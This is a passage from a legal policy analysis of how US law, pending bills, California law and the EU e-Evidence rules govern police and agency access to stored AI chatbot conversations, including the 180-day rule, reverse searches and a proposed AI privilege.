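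The 180-day line would therefore mainly expose chats that users chose to keep or that a default setting kept for them. Someone who deletes every chat within 30 days would have none old enough for the weaker rule to cover. Another person who typed the same prompts but never looked at the settings could lose the warrant requirement for most of them. Chat histories strengthen Kerr's 2013 criticism that cheap storage had left the 1986 law "exactly backwards", since the law is stricter about live wiretapping than about stored records.

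### Whether privacy interests fade with time

The most respectable of the four reasons is that older information tends to be less sensitive. *Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon* (2019), a technical paper on protecting data that grows over time, gives less weight to older privacy losses, much as economists give less weight to distant costs. It does so because people change their habits and addresses, so a disclosure from years ago reveals less about them now. The paper also suggests that discounting fits people's behavior better than their stated attitudes. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) similarly predicts that records of people's movements will become less sensitive with time.

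Some chats do become less sensitive with age, such as a question about where to park tonight, but a diagnosis or an account of abuse can stay sensitive for life. The 2019 paper tested its methods on household electricity readings, which are much more alike than the contents of a chat history.

Old information can also become more sensitive. According to *Forgetting the Forgotten with Letheia, Concealing Content Deletion from Persistent Observers* (2017), the sensitivity of what people share online changes "drastically and unpredictably" with time and life events. A joke about an employer matters more once the person who made it sues that employer. Laws also change over time and differ between states, so a question that once seemed safe may become risky. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried about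 government access to conversations on reproductive health, including abortion. One imagined someone combining a prompt with an IP address to conclude that "this person is in Texas and they're looking up this information".

Even if the privacy interest in a chat faded steadily, that would not naturally lead to a sudden drop in legal protection. If the interest halved every year, about 71 percent of it would remain on day 180, and one more day would reduce that by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Legal deadlines are always a little arbitrary, and that alone is not a strong objection, but here a small loss of privacy would lower the standard the government must meet from probable cause to mere relevance.

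People who care less about old data may also want it deleted. In the interview study *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), participants had generally become more private over the years but struggled to apply their new preferences to what they had already shared. One wanted companies to delete information after a set period. That wish supports automatic deletion, and making the same information easier for the police to get would be an odd response to it.

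### Deciding how old a chat is

An age rule also needs a date to count from, and chat logs often have several. Suppose the fraud suspect reopens last year's conversation about the invoices and types "make it sound more official". As *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) explains, most chat systems resend the conversation history to the model with each new question, so the company has just received and processed the year-old text again.

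Congress could measure a conversation's age from its first message, but then a prompt typed today in a year-old conversation would count as a year old. If each new message reset the conversation's age, a one-word message would restore the warrant requirement for the whole thread. Dating each message separately is the most sensible choice, but a detective could then subpoena last year's messages while needing a warrant for today's, even though today's reply might repeat most of last year's text.

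Memories are even harder to date. According to OpenAI's help page, reproduced in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), ChatGPT may save details as memories without being asked. If a memory's age were counted from the day ChatGPT wrote it, ChatGPT could therefore restart the 180-day period without the user knowing. Counting from the original chat would require OpenAI to track where each memory came from.

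ChatGPT also stores a memory separately from the chat it came from. Under an age rule, the detective might need a warrant for the memory but only a subpoena for the chat, which contains the same fact in more detail.

Copies made for safety review or at the government's request raise the same problem. If a reviewer flags an eight-month-old chat today, that creates a new file with old contents. In a case described by the ACLU, investigators demanded that a provider preserve someone's emails, then took nine months to return with a warrant, past the 180-day mark.

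A drafter could solve some of this by counting the 180 days from when the user typed the words. That would work for prompts, but it would leave out much of what distinguishes a chatbot's records from a mailbox. Pell and Salgado argue that the Act's exceptions for old and already opened content suit AI even less than they suit email.

### The case for a weaker tier

Police cannot always show probable cause at the start of an investigation. They may have only a suspicion and a name, and the evidence they need to get a warrant for a chat log may be in the log itself. The Department of Justice made a similar argument to Congress in 2015, saying that some investigations might never reach the warrant stage without an earlier source of information.

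The Department was talking about non-content records, though, and its own example shows how useful they can be. Investigators had photographs of a man abusing his young son, but he was hiding behind an anonymous network. Undercover chats led them to an intermediate computer, and its routing records led to an IP address. They then got a physical address by subpoenaing the internet provider. Police arrested three people and rescued a child from continuing abuse, and nobody had to read stored messages without a warrant. Investigators can use account records from an AI company in the same way, and can have the chats preserved while they work.

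Investigators at an early stage of a case also have no particular need for old chats. A detective looking into a fraud that began last month needs last month's conversations, which an age rule would fully protect.

The case for easier access is stronger in civil enforcement, because agencies such as the SEC cannot get criminal warrants. The Department gave the example of executives who use personal email accounts to keep discussing an unlawful agreement between their companies. Today one of them might ask a chatbot how to word the agreement so it looks innocent. If the executive denies having the chatbot account, subpoenaing the executive may produce nothing.

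An age rule would be a poor way to fill that gap. The agency could get a conversation from seven months ago but not one from five months ago, even if its need were the same. If Congress wants to give civil agencies access, it can set how hard they must first try to get the chats from the user and what a judge must find. The dispute over email has already led to proposals of that kind.

People also want the authorities to see chats that reveal a danger to others, a concern that is hard to dismiss after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But the Act's emergency exception has no age limit and requires no legal process. Signs of an imminent attack are also likely to be in recent chats, so easing access only to older chats would not help investigators find them. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, companies' criteria for reporting users and their error rates are almost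 entirely hidden from the public. Companies may need clearer standards for these decisions, but making old chats easier to subpoena would not improve them.

Perhaps the best age-based argument for easier access is that a three-year-old chat may be the only good evidence left of an old crime, since witnesses forget and people throw away their papers. That makes the chat valuable, but it doesn't explain why police could not get a warrant. Investigators on an old case usually have more time to establish probable cause than those chasing a suspect who may flee.

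### How users and providers might respond

Someone who knew about the rule could avoid it by deleting chats before day 181 or by using temporary ones, and careful criminals have the strongest reason to do this. The less protected older chats would then mostly belong to people who had nothing to hide or had never heard of the rule, and to careless criminals.

Few people seem likely to know about the 180-day rule. In a 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of AI users, only 25 percent knew that courts or the police might be able to subpoena chatbot records, CyberInsider reported. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* reports from the same survey that a third of all users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. The search company markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in alarming results, but these are plausible.

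A provider might respond to the rule by deleting chats on day 180 by default and advertising that it does so, much as Google changed how it stored location data after years of police demands. Investigators would then lose the older chats, including those they could have obtained with a warrant. A company that relies on long memories to make its chatbot useful would probably keep the chats and accept more subpoenas. Police would have a new reason to press for longer retention, since the weaker protection for older chats helps them only if providers keep chats for more than 180 days.

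The rule might also make people more careful about what they type. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet activity the US government was monitoring. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data to compare searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the news. The Brennan Center cites an analysis of such data that found a five percent drop in US searches for terms likely to interest the government, such as "dirty bomb".

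Jon Penney found a larger effect on Wikipedia. Views of articles about terrorist groups and their methods fell by nearly 30 percent after the surveillance became widely known, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Views fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated especially sensitive. Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal, so many people who stayed away were probably just avoiding suspicion.

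It is less clear how long such effects last. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that the searches returned to normal after a few months. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* acknowledges long-standing skepticism about chilling effects and significant gaps in the evidence. People may also decide that a service is worth the risk. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes research on chatbots in group chats, which found that even users who knew a lot about what the bots could access typically kept using them.

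These studies measured reactions to a worldwide scandal about mass surveillance. A change in the legal process for obtaining old chat logs would attract far less attention, so the average effect would probably be small. The effect could be much larger for people with a specific fear, such as the women who worried about questions on abortion. They are also the people most likely to learn about the rule.

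The first 180 days of protection would be worth little to cautious users who keep their chat history. Every saved chat eventually becomes more than 180 days old, so they would have to plan for the weaker standard whenever they decide what to type.

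## Other rules that could govern access to chat logs

Dropping the 180-day cutoff would leave open what should replace it. Suppose the fraud suspect has used one ChatGPT account for three years and deleted nothing. The history includes the year-old conversation about the invoices, a chat from two and a half years ago about a medical diagnosis, and one from last week about prison sentences for fraud. OpenAI also has login times, IP addresses and payment details. Under the current Act's text, only last week's chat could require a warrant, and only if a court decided OpenAI was storing it as an ECS backup.

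Courts may eventually require a warrant for all three chats, but they work slowly. According to Brookings, Michael Dreeben, who argued *Carpenter* for the government, warned against leaving the issue entirely to the Supreme Court. The justices decided *Carpenter* more than seven years after the search, and by the time they decided *Chatrie*, Google had redesigned the feature at issue. Congress could in principle act sooner and protect more than the Constitution requires, although members have introduced bills to update the law in every Congress for the past 15 years.

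### The Email Privacy Act of 2026

The simplest replacement for the 180-day rule is a warrant requirement for all content. Representatives Suzan DelBene, a Democrat, and Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced the latest such bill, H.R. 9016, on May 22, 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. The Office of Representative Warren Davidson (2026) announced it on June 2 together with a Senate version, S. 4649, from Ron Wyden and Mike Lee. Neither chamber appeared to have voted on it by early December.

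| | The Act now | Under H.R. 9016 |
|---|---|---|
| Content held by an ECS | Warrant for the first 180 days in electronic storage, then weaker process | Warrant at any age |
| Content held by an RCS | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | Warrant |
| Basic customer records | Administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena | The same, or a civil discovery subpoena |
| Other non-content records | 2703(d) order or warrant | 2703(d) order or warrant |
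| Notice to the customer | The government must give it when it uses a subpoena or 2703(d) order for content | The provider may give it, unless a court forbids it |

In section 2703(a), the bill strikes the words that limit the warrant rule to messages in electronic storage "for one hundred and eighty days or less", along with the sentence that puts older messages under subsection (b). It then adds remote computing services to the warrant rule and repeals subsection (b). The detective would no longer have to work out when the suspect typed something, whether anyone had opened it, or whether OpenAI held it as an ECS or an RCS. He would need a warrant for all three chats but could still get the login times and payment details with a subpoena.

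Some of the smaller clauses address complaints from investigators. A warrant could set a deadline for the provider's response; otherwise, the provider would have to respond "promptly". Government lawyers in civil cases could use a discovery subpoena to find out who owns an account, for example when a landlord denies sending racist texts. Another clause preserves Congress's subpoena power, so a congressional committee might still demand chat logs without a warrant.

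The notice clause does less for users than its sponsors suggest. Repealing subsection (b) removes the government's own duty to notify customers, and the bill puts no new one in its place. It lets the provider warn the customer unless a court forbids it, which OpenAI and Anthropic already promise to do. (The bill labels this clause subsection (h), a letter that Congress gave to a different provision in 2018. The sponsors may have reused the text of an older bill.)

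The bill has unusually broad support. *Lee Cosponsors Bipartisan Email Privacy Act to Protect Americans from Warrantless Searches* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) lists 23 endorsers, including the ACLU, EFF, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Tax Reform. Wyden argued that only one federal appeals court decision (*Warshak*) now prevents the government from accessing old email without a warrant.

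The SEC's old objection, that it cannot get warrants, also applies to H.R. 9016. Ayoub and James (2026) write in *No Warrant, No Problem* that numerous federal agencies can obtain sensitive data without probable cause or a judge's advance approval. The lawyer Stewart Baker raised a similar objection, arguing that because the government can subpoena documents someone keeps at home, it makes little sense to require a warrant for the same documents online. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted this argument and called it disingenuous. A subpoena for papers at home normally goes to their owner, and H.R. 9016 would still let an agency subpoena the suspect. The bill would only stop the agency from using a subpoena to get the chats from OpenAI.

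### Gaps in the bill when the provider runs a chatbot

The sponsors present H.R. 9016 as a bill about email, and some of its clauses are hard to apply to conversations with an AI.

One clause keeps the government's existing powers over a communication if its sender or recipient is "an officer, director, employee, or agent of the provider" acting in that role. The clause seems to be meant for corporate email, so that a company that runs its own mail server can't insist on a warrant for its business correspondence just because it is also a provider. But a prosecutor could argue that ChatGPT answers on OpenAI's behalf, which would make it OpenAI's agent and the recipient of every prompt. If a court agreed, the exception would cover a suspect's whole ChatGPT history.

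In law, though, an agent is normally a person. The law professor Ira Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that an agent consents to act for someone else and owes that person duties, and that AI systems are not legal persons and can do neither. The other words in the clause also describe people. The argument should therefore fail for ordinary chats. Some doubt remains because AI companies now sell products they call agents, but a drafter could remove it by limiting the clause to human beings. The argument is stronger for a complaint typed into OpenAI's customer-service chatbot, since the user means to write to the company.

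The condition that a provider hold content "solely" for storage or processing would disappear from the rules on what the government can compel, because the bill repeals the subsection that contains it. The condition would remain in section 2702, which governs what a provider may disclose voluntarily. The bill rewords the sentence that introduces the condition there but does not change the condition itself. If OpenAI is only an RCS, and its permission to use chats for advertising or training breaks the condition, the detective would need a warrant to demand the history, but OpenAI could hand it over without being asked.

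The gap is much smaller if OpenAI is an ECS. For an ECS, the bill extends the ban on voluntary disclosure beyond content in electronic storage to content "otherwise stored, held, or maintained" by the service. That would undercut part of the California Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Pina*, which treated messages as outside electronic storage because the companies also kept them for profit. Whether a provider is an ECS would therefore no longer matter for warrants, but it would still affect what the provider can disclose voluntarily.

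A more serious problem is that H.R. 9016 leaves the definitions of ECS and RCS unchanged. If judges went further than Corley did in the Tumbler Ridge case and held that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, the bill would protect none of the suspect's three years of chats. Only the Fourth Amendment and state law could still protect them.

### Pell and Salgado's broader draft

Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado published draft legislation in March 2026 that also starts from a single warrant rule for content. Unlike H.R. 9016, it defines "processing services". Pell and Salgado say the definition reflects modern architectures and prepares the Act for the future. Both the definition of an RCS and the "solely" condition depend on what counts as processing, so the wording could decide whether the Act covers chatbots at all. If the definition counted choosing advertisements as processing, as the two argued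 in 2024, the Act would still cover the suspect's free, ad-supported account. Such a definition would also let companies use people's chats in many ways without the chats losing the Act's protection, which some privacy advocates may not like.

The draft adds a suppression remedy, which would let a court exclude evidence obtained in violation of the Fourth Amendment or specified parts of the Act. The Act has no such remedy today, which helps explain why its meaning is so unsettled. Defendants have little reason to argue about what a statute means if they cannot use it to exclude evidence. Perkins Coie notes that the Act has not been central to the analysis in cases like *Riley* and *Carpenter*. Prosecutors would probably resist the suppression remedy more than any other part of the draft, because they could lose reliable evidence of a crime over a mistake about process.

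Pell and Salgado would also require notice to users and give providers a clearer role in raising objections. Another provision of their draft deals with defendants like Adrian Pina, who need a provider's stored messages to defend themselves. The draft also clarifies that key exceptions to the ban on disclosure allow a company to disclose a chat but do not require it to.

Other papers in the same series make proposals that matter for chat logs. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) also proposes a suppression remedy, along with an explicit right for providers to challenge orders. David Kris's "Data Proxy Act" addresses secrecy orders. According to Brookings, it would let a customer name a trusted third party as a proxy in advance. If a court barred the provider from warning the customer, the provider could warn the proxy with the court's approval,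 and the proxy could object. Jennifer Daskal would require the government to seek data in an organization's account from the organization itself, such as an employer or university, before going to the provider, unless the organization is under suspicion. Brookings says the Justice Department's written policy already favors this approach.

The House recently passed a bipartisan bill by voice vote to make prosecutors' nondisclosure orders under the Act more transparent, according to Law360's *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders*.

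### Warrant clauses in chatbot bills

A legislature could avoid the argument about ECS and RCS by writing a rule specifically for chatbot companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and two other groups included such a rule in a model bill for state legislatures. Their *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would prevent companies from giving law enforcement access to chats "without the proper warrant". EPIC reports that a federal bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, has a similar clause for chat logs.

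Such a clause would protect all three of the suspect's chats from both subpoenas and voluntary disclosure. This breadth is also a weakness, because without an exception for emergencies, OpenAI could not have told the FBI about the Florida man's threats. A state law also generally could not excuse a company from obeying a valid federal subpoena.

New Jersey has advanced the model furthest so far. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that members introduced Assembly Bill A5607 on October 5 and that a committee approved it on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence. In mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. The bill would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years, but it is unclear whether it keeps the model's warrant clause.

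A two-year retention limit would erase the suspect's chat about the diagnosis but leave the one about the invoices. It would do little to fix the 180-day rule, because if the suspect used ChatGPT at a steady rate, about three-quarters of the remaining history would still be more than 180 days old. But the limit would keep old chats from everyone who might want them, including the SEC, a divorcing spouse's lawyer and a hacker, whereas a warrant rule affects only the government.

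Few legislators seem to consider police access when they write chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 such bills in 37 states. It sorts the advancing bills by provisions such as age checks, disclosures and advertising limits, and has no category for government access.

### Tiers by kind of data in California and the European Union

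Laws in force in California and the European Union classify stored data by type, regardless of its age. The table gives the main thresholds.

| | California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act (2015) | EU e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Warrant | Order from or approved by a judge, for an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years or a listed offense |
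| Login times and IP addresses | Warrant | The same as for content, unless the only purpose is to identify the user |
| Customer's name and contact details | No warrant needed | Order from or approved by a judge or prosecutor, for any criminal offense |

The California statute covers more than the federal bill. It treats information about a communication, such as its time and IP address, much like the communication itself, while federal law often requires only a subpoena for that information. It also defines an electronic communication service to include one that stores such information, which makes it easier to argue that a chatbot qualifies.

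A California warrant must, where reasonable, specify the period, accounts and types of information it covers. A judge could limit the detective to the weeks around the false invoices, which would exclude the diagnosis from 18 months earlier. If OpenAI sent it anyway, the police would have to seal anything unrelated to the warrant's purpose. The statute also requires notice to the target, which a court can delay, and lets defendants ask a court to exclude evidence obtained in violation of the statute. It permits subpoenas outside criminal investigations where state and federal law otherwise allow them, which partly avoids the problem for civil agencies.

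EFF, the ACLU and large technology companies backed the California law. The best argument against copying it nationally is that requiring probable cause for routing records could have stopped the Justice Department's child abuse case at the start. The California law binds only state and local agencies, so FBI agents in California don't have to follow it.

Since August 18, 2026, the EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider's establishment or representative in another, instead of asking that country's authorities to collect it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and authorities can issue it only if they could get the same data in a similar domestic case. Providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.

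Fraud can carry five years in prison in Germany, so a German judge could order the invoice chat. The test depends on both the seriousness of the offense and the sensitivity of the data, and the American rules for stored messages have no such test. Under the Act, police can seek someone's chats over a minor offense as long as they meet the standard for the warrant or subpoena. But investigators might fairly object that a maximum sentence is a crude measure, and that some online harassment that does real harm may fall below the threshold.

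The regulation may not cover every chatbot. Besides communications services, it covers services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of what they offer. ChatGPT plausibly fits that description because it saves history and memories, but a tool that deletes each exchange would be harder to include. An American company may also face conflicting laws. If the Stored Communications Act covers the company, it generally forbids giving content to a foreign government unless that government has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. There are only two such agreements so far, according to Brookings, and Daskal proposes allowing one with the EU.

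### Ohm's ban on reverse searches

All of these rules work best when the police already know whose account they want. A warrant requirement protects users less when a company might search thousands of people's chats to find one suspect. In *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that these "reverse searches" likely violate the Fourth Amendment and that the current Act probably does not authorize them. He proposes a new section 2703A that would ban reverse searches unless Congress has specifically permitted the type.

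At first, he would permit only geofence warrants. Police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that they need the search, as they must for a wiretap. A judge would oversee the three-step process from *Chatrie*, and the law would cap how many people the provider could identify. Searches by prompt would remain banned until Congress allowed them.

Suppose the victim has kept one of the false invoices, and the detective asks OpenAI to list every account that generated an invoice with the same wording. Ohm's rule would forbid that request. But once the detective has the suspect's name, the rule does not limit how much of the three-year history the police may read or specify what they must show to get it, so it could supplement a warrant rule but not replace one.

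The ban would be difficult to defend if it stopped a search as narrow as the Sherlock Holmes warrant in a child abuse case. Pfefferkorn calls this a reverse prompt warrant, and it fits Ohm's description of a search for an unknown person based on what that person typed. An exception for prompts that should match a single account would solve the problem, provided that a judge, not the police, decided whether the description was specific enough.

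A bill described by CoastTV, a Delaware station, takes a similar approach. It would allow reverse keyword searches only for the most serious crimes, limit the results to five, and require police to destroy unrelated information. A cap of five would permit the Sherlock Holmes search but block a search for everyone who asked how to get blood out of a carpet. The company would still have to search all its users' chats to count the matches, so the cap would mainly protect people from being named.

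Police can point to cases that these searches helped to solve, and a search log may be the only lead when there is no witness or suspect. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* describes a Colorado arson and murder investigation in which officers got a warrant for data on anyone who had searched for variations of the victim's address in the weeks before the fire.

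In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which receive these demands, supported a New York bill to ban reverse searches through a trade group, according to *Geofence Warrants and Reverse Keyword Warrants are So Invasive* (Guariglia, 2022). The ACLU of Northern California's page *Stop Reverse Demand Warrants (AB 793)* lists a similar California bill as inactive.

### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

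Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly asked for stronger protection for chatbot conversations, of the kind people get when they talk to doctors, lawyers and therapists, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. He has been less keen on privacy regulation in general. The Record's *Sam Altman* reported that he told a privacy conference in Washington it was too early for such rules and that the right approach was to respond quickly "as the problems emerge".

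If last week's question about prison terms were privileged, the detective could not use it even with a warrant. Privilege would also stop the victim who is suing over the invoices from using it, which a warrant rule would not do.

The suspect would gain less from a privilege than this suggests, because any workable version would need an exception for fraud and other crimes, and the request for help with false invoices would clearly fall within it. The diagnosis and the question about prison would have a stronger claim to protection, but someone would have to sort through three years of chats, including conversations that begin with a tax question and end with a confession. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, raises this problem of mixed-purpose chats and adds that a drafter would also have to classify stored memories and the records of AI agents' actions.

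Robbins opposes any privilege for chatbot conversations. He argues that existing privileges depend on a human relationship of trust, an enforceable duty to keep secrets, a protected purpose, and a public interest large enough to justify losing evidence. A therapist can lose their license for revealing a patient's secrets, whereas an AI company can rewrite its privacy policy. He also thinks a privilege would lead people to pass ordinary documents through a chatbot to hide them from a court. The argument that there is little evidence a privilege is needed seems strong, since people already tell chatbots a great deal without one.

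Robbins warns that a privilege would chiefly protect providers from scrutiny. It might, for example, have kept the 20 million conversations from the news organizations suing OpenAI. The International Center for Law & Economics asks whether the provider should be able to assert the privilege on the user's behalf, and finds it hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the provider reads them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might have to cover only chats that the provider cannot read or is legally forbidden to read. Most consumer ChatGPT chats would not qualify today.

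The case for a narrower privilege is strongest for people who use a chatbot because they cannot get a professional. Courts have extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Roth and Wexler (2026) observe in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Robbins describes that rule as covering help for the lawyer, which apparently leaves out help for the client. They also quote another commentator, Jonah Perlin, who advises people to avoid these tools and hire lawyers who can use them. That is sound advice for Bradley Heppner, who had lawyers, but it is little use to a tenant facing eviction who cannot afford one.

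Robbins would protect the most sensitive conversations with confidentiality laws for particular uses, such as mental health support or help after a sexual assault. These laws could require companies to delete chats after a short time by default, forbid training on them unless the user agrees, and let a judge authorize access in serious cases or when someone's life is at risk. Independent auditors would check that companies complied. The company might then have deleted the chat about the diagnosis long before the detective asked for it. If not, the detective would have to persuade a judge that the case was serious enough to justify access.
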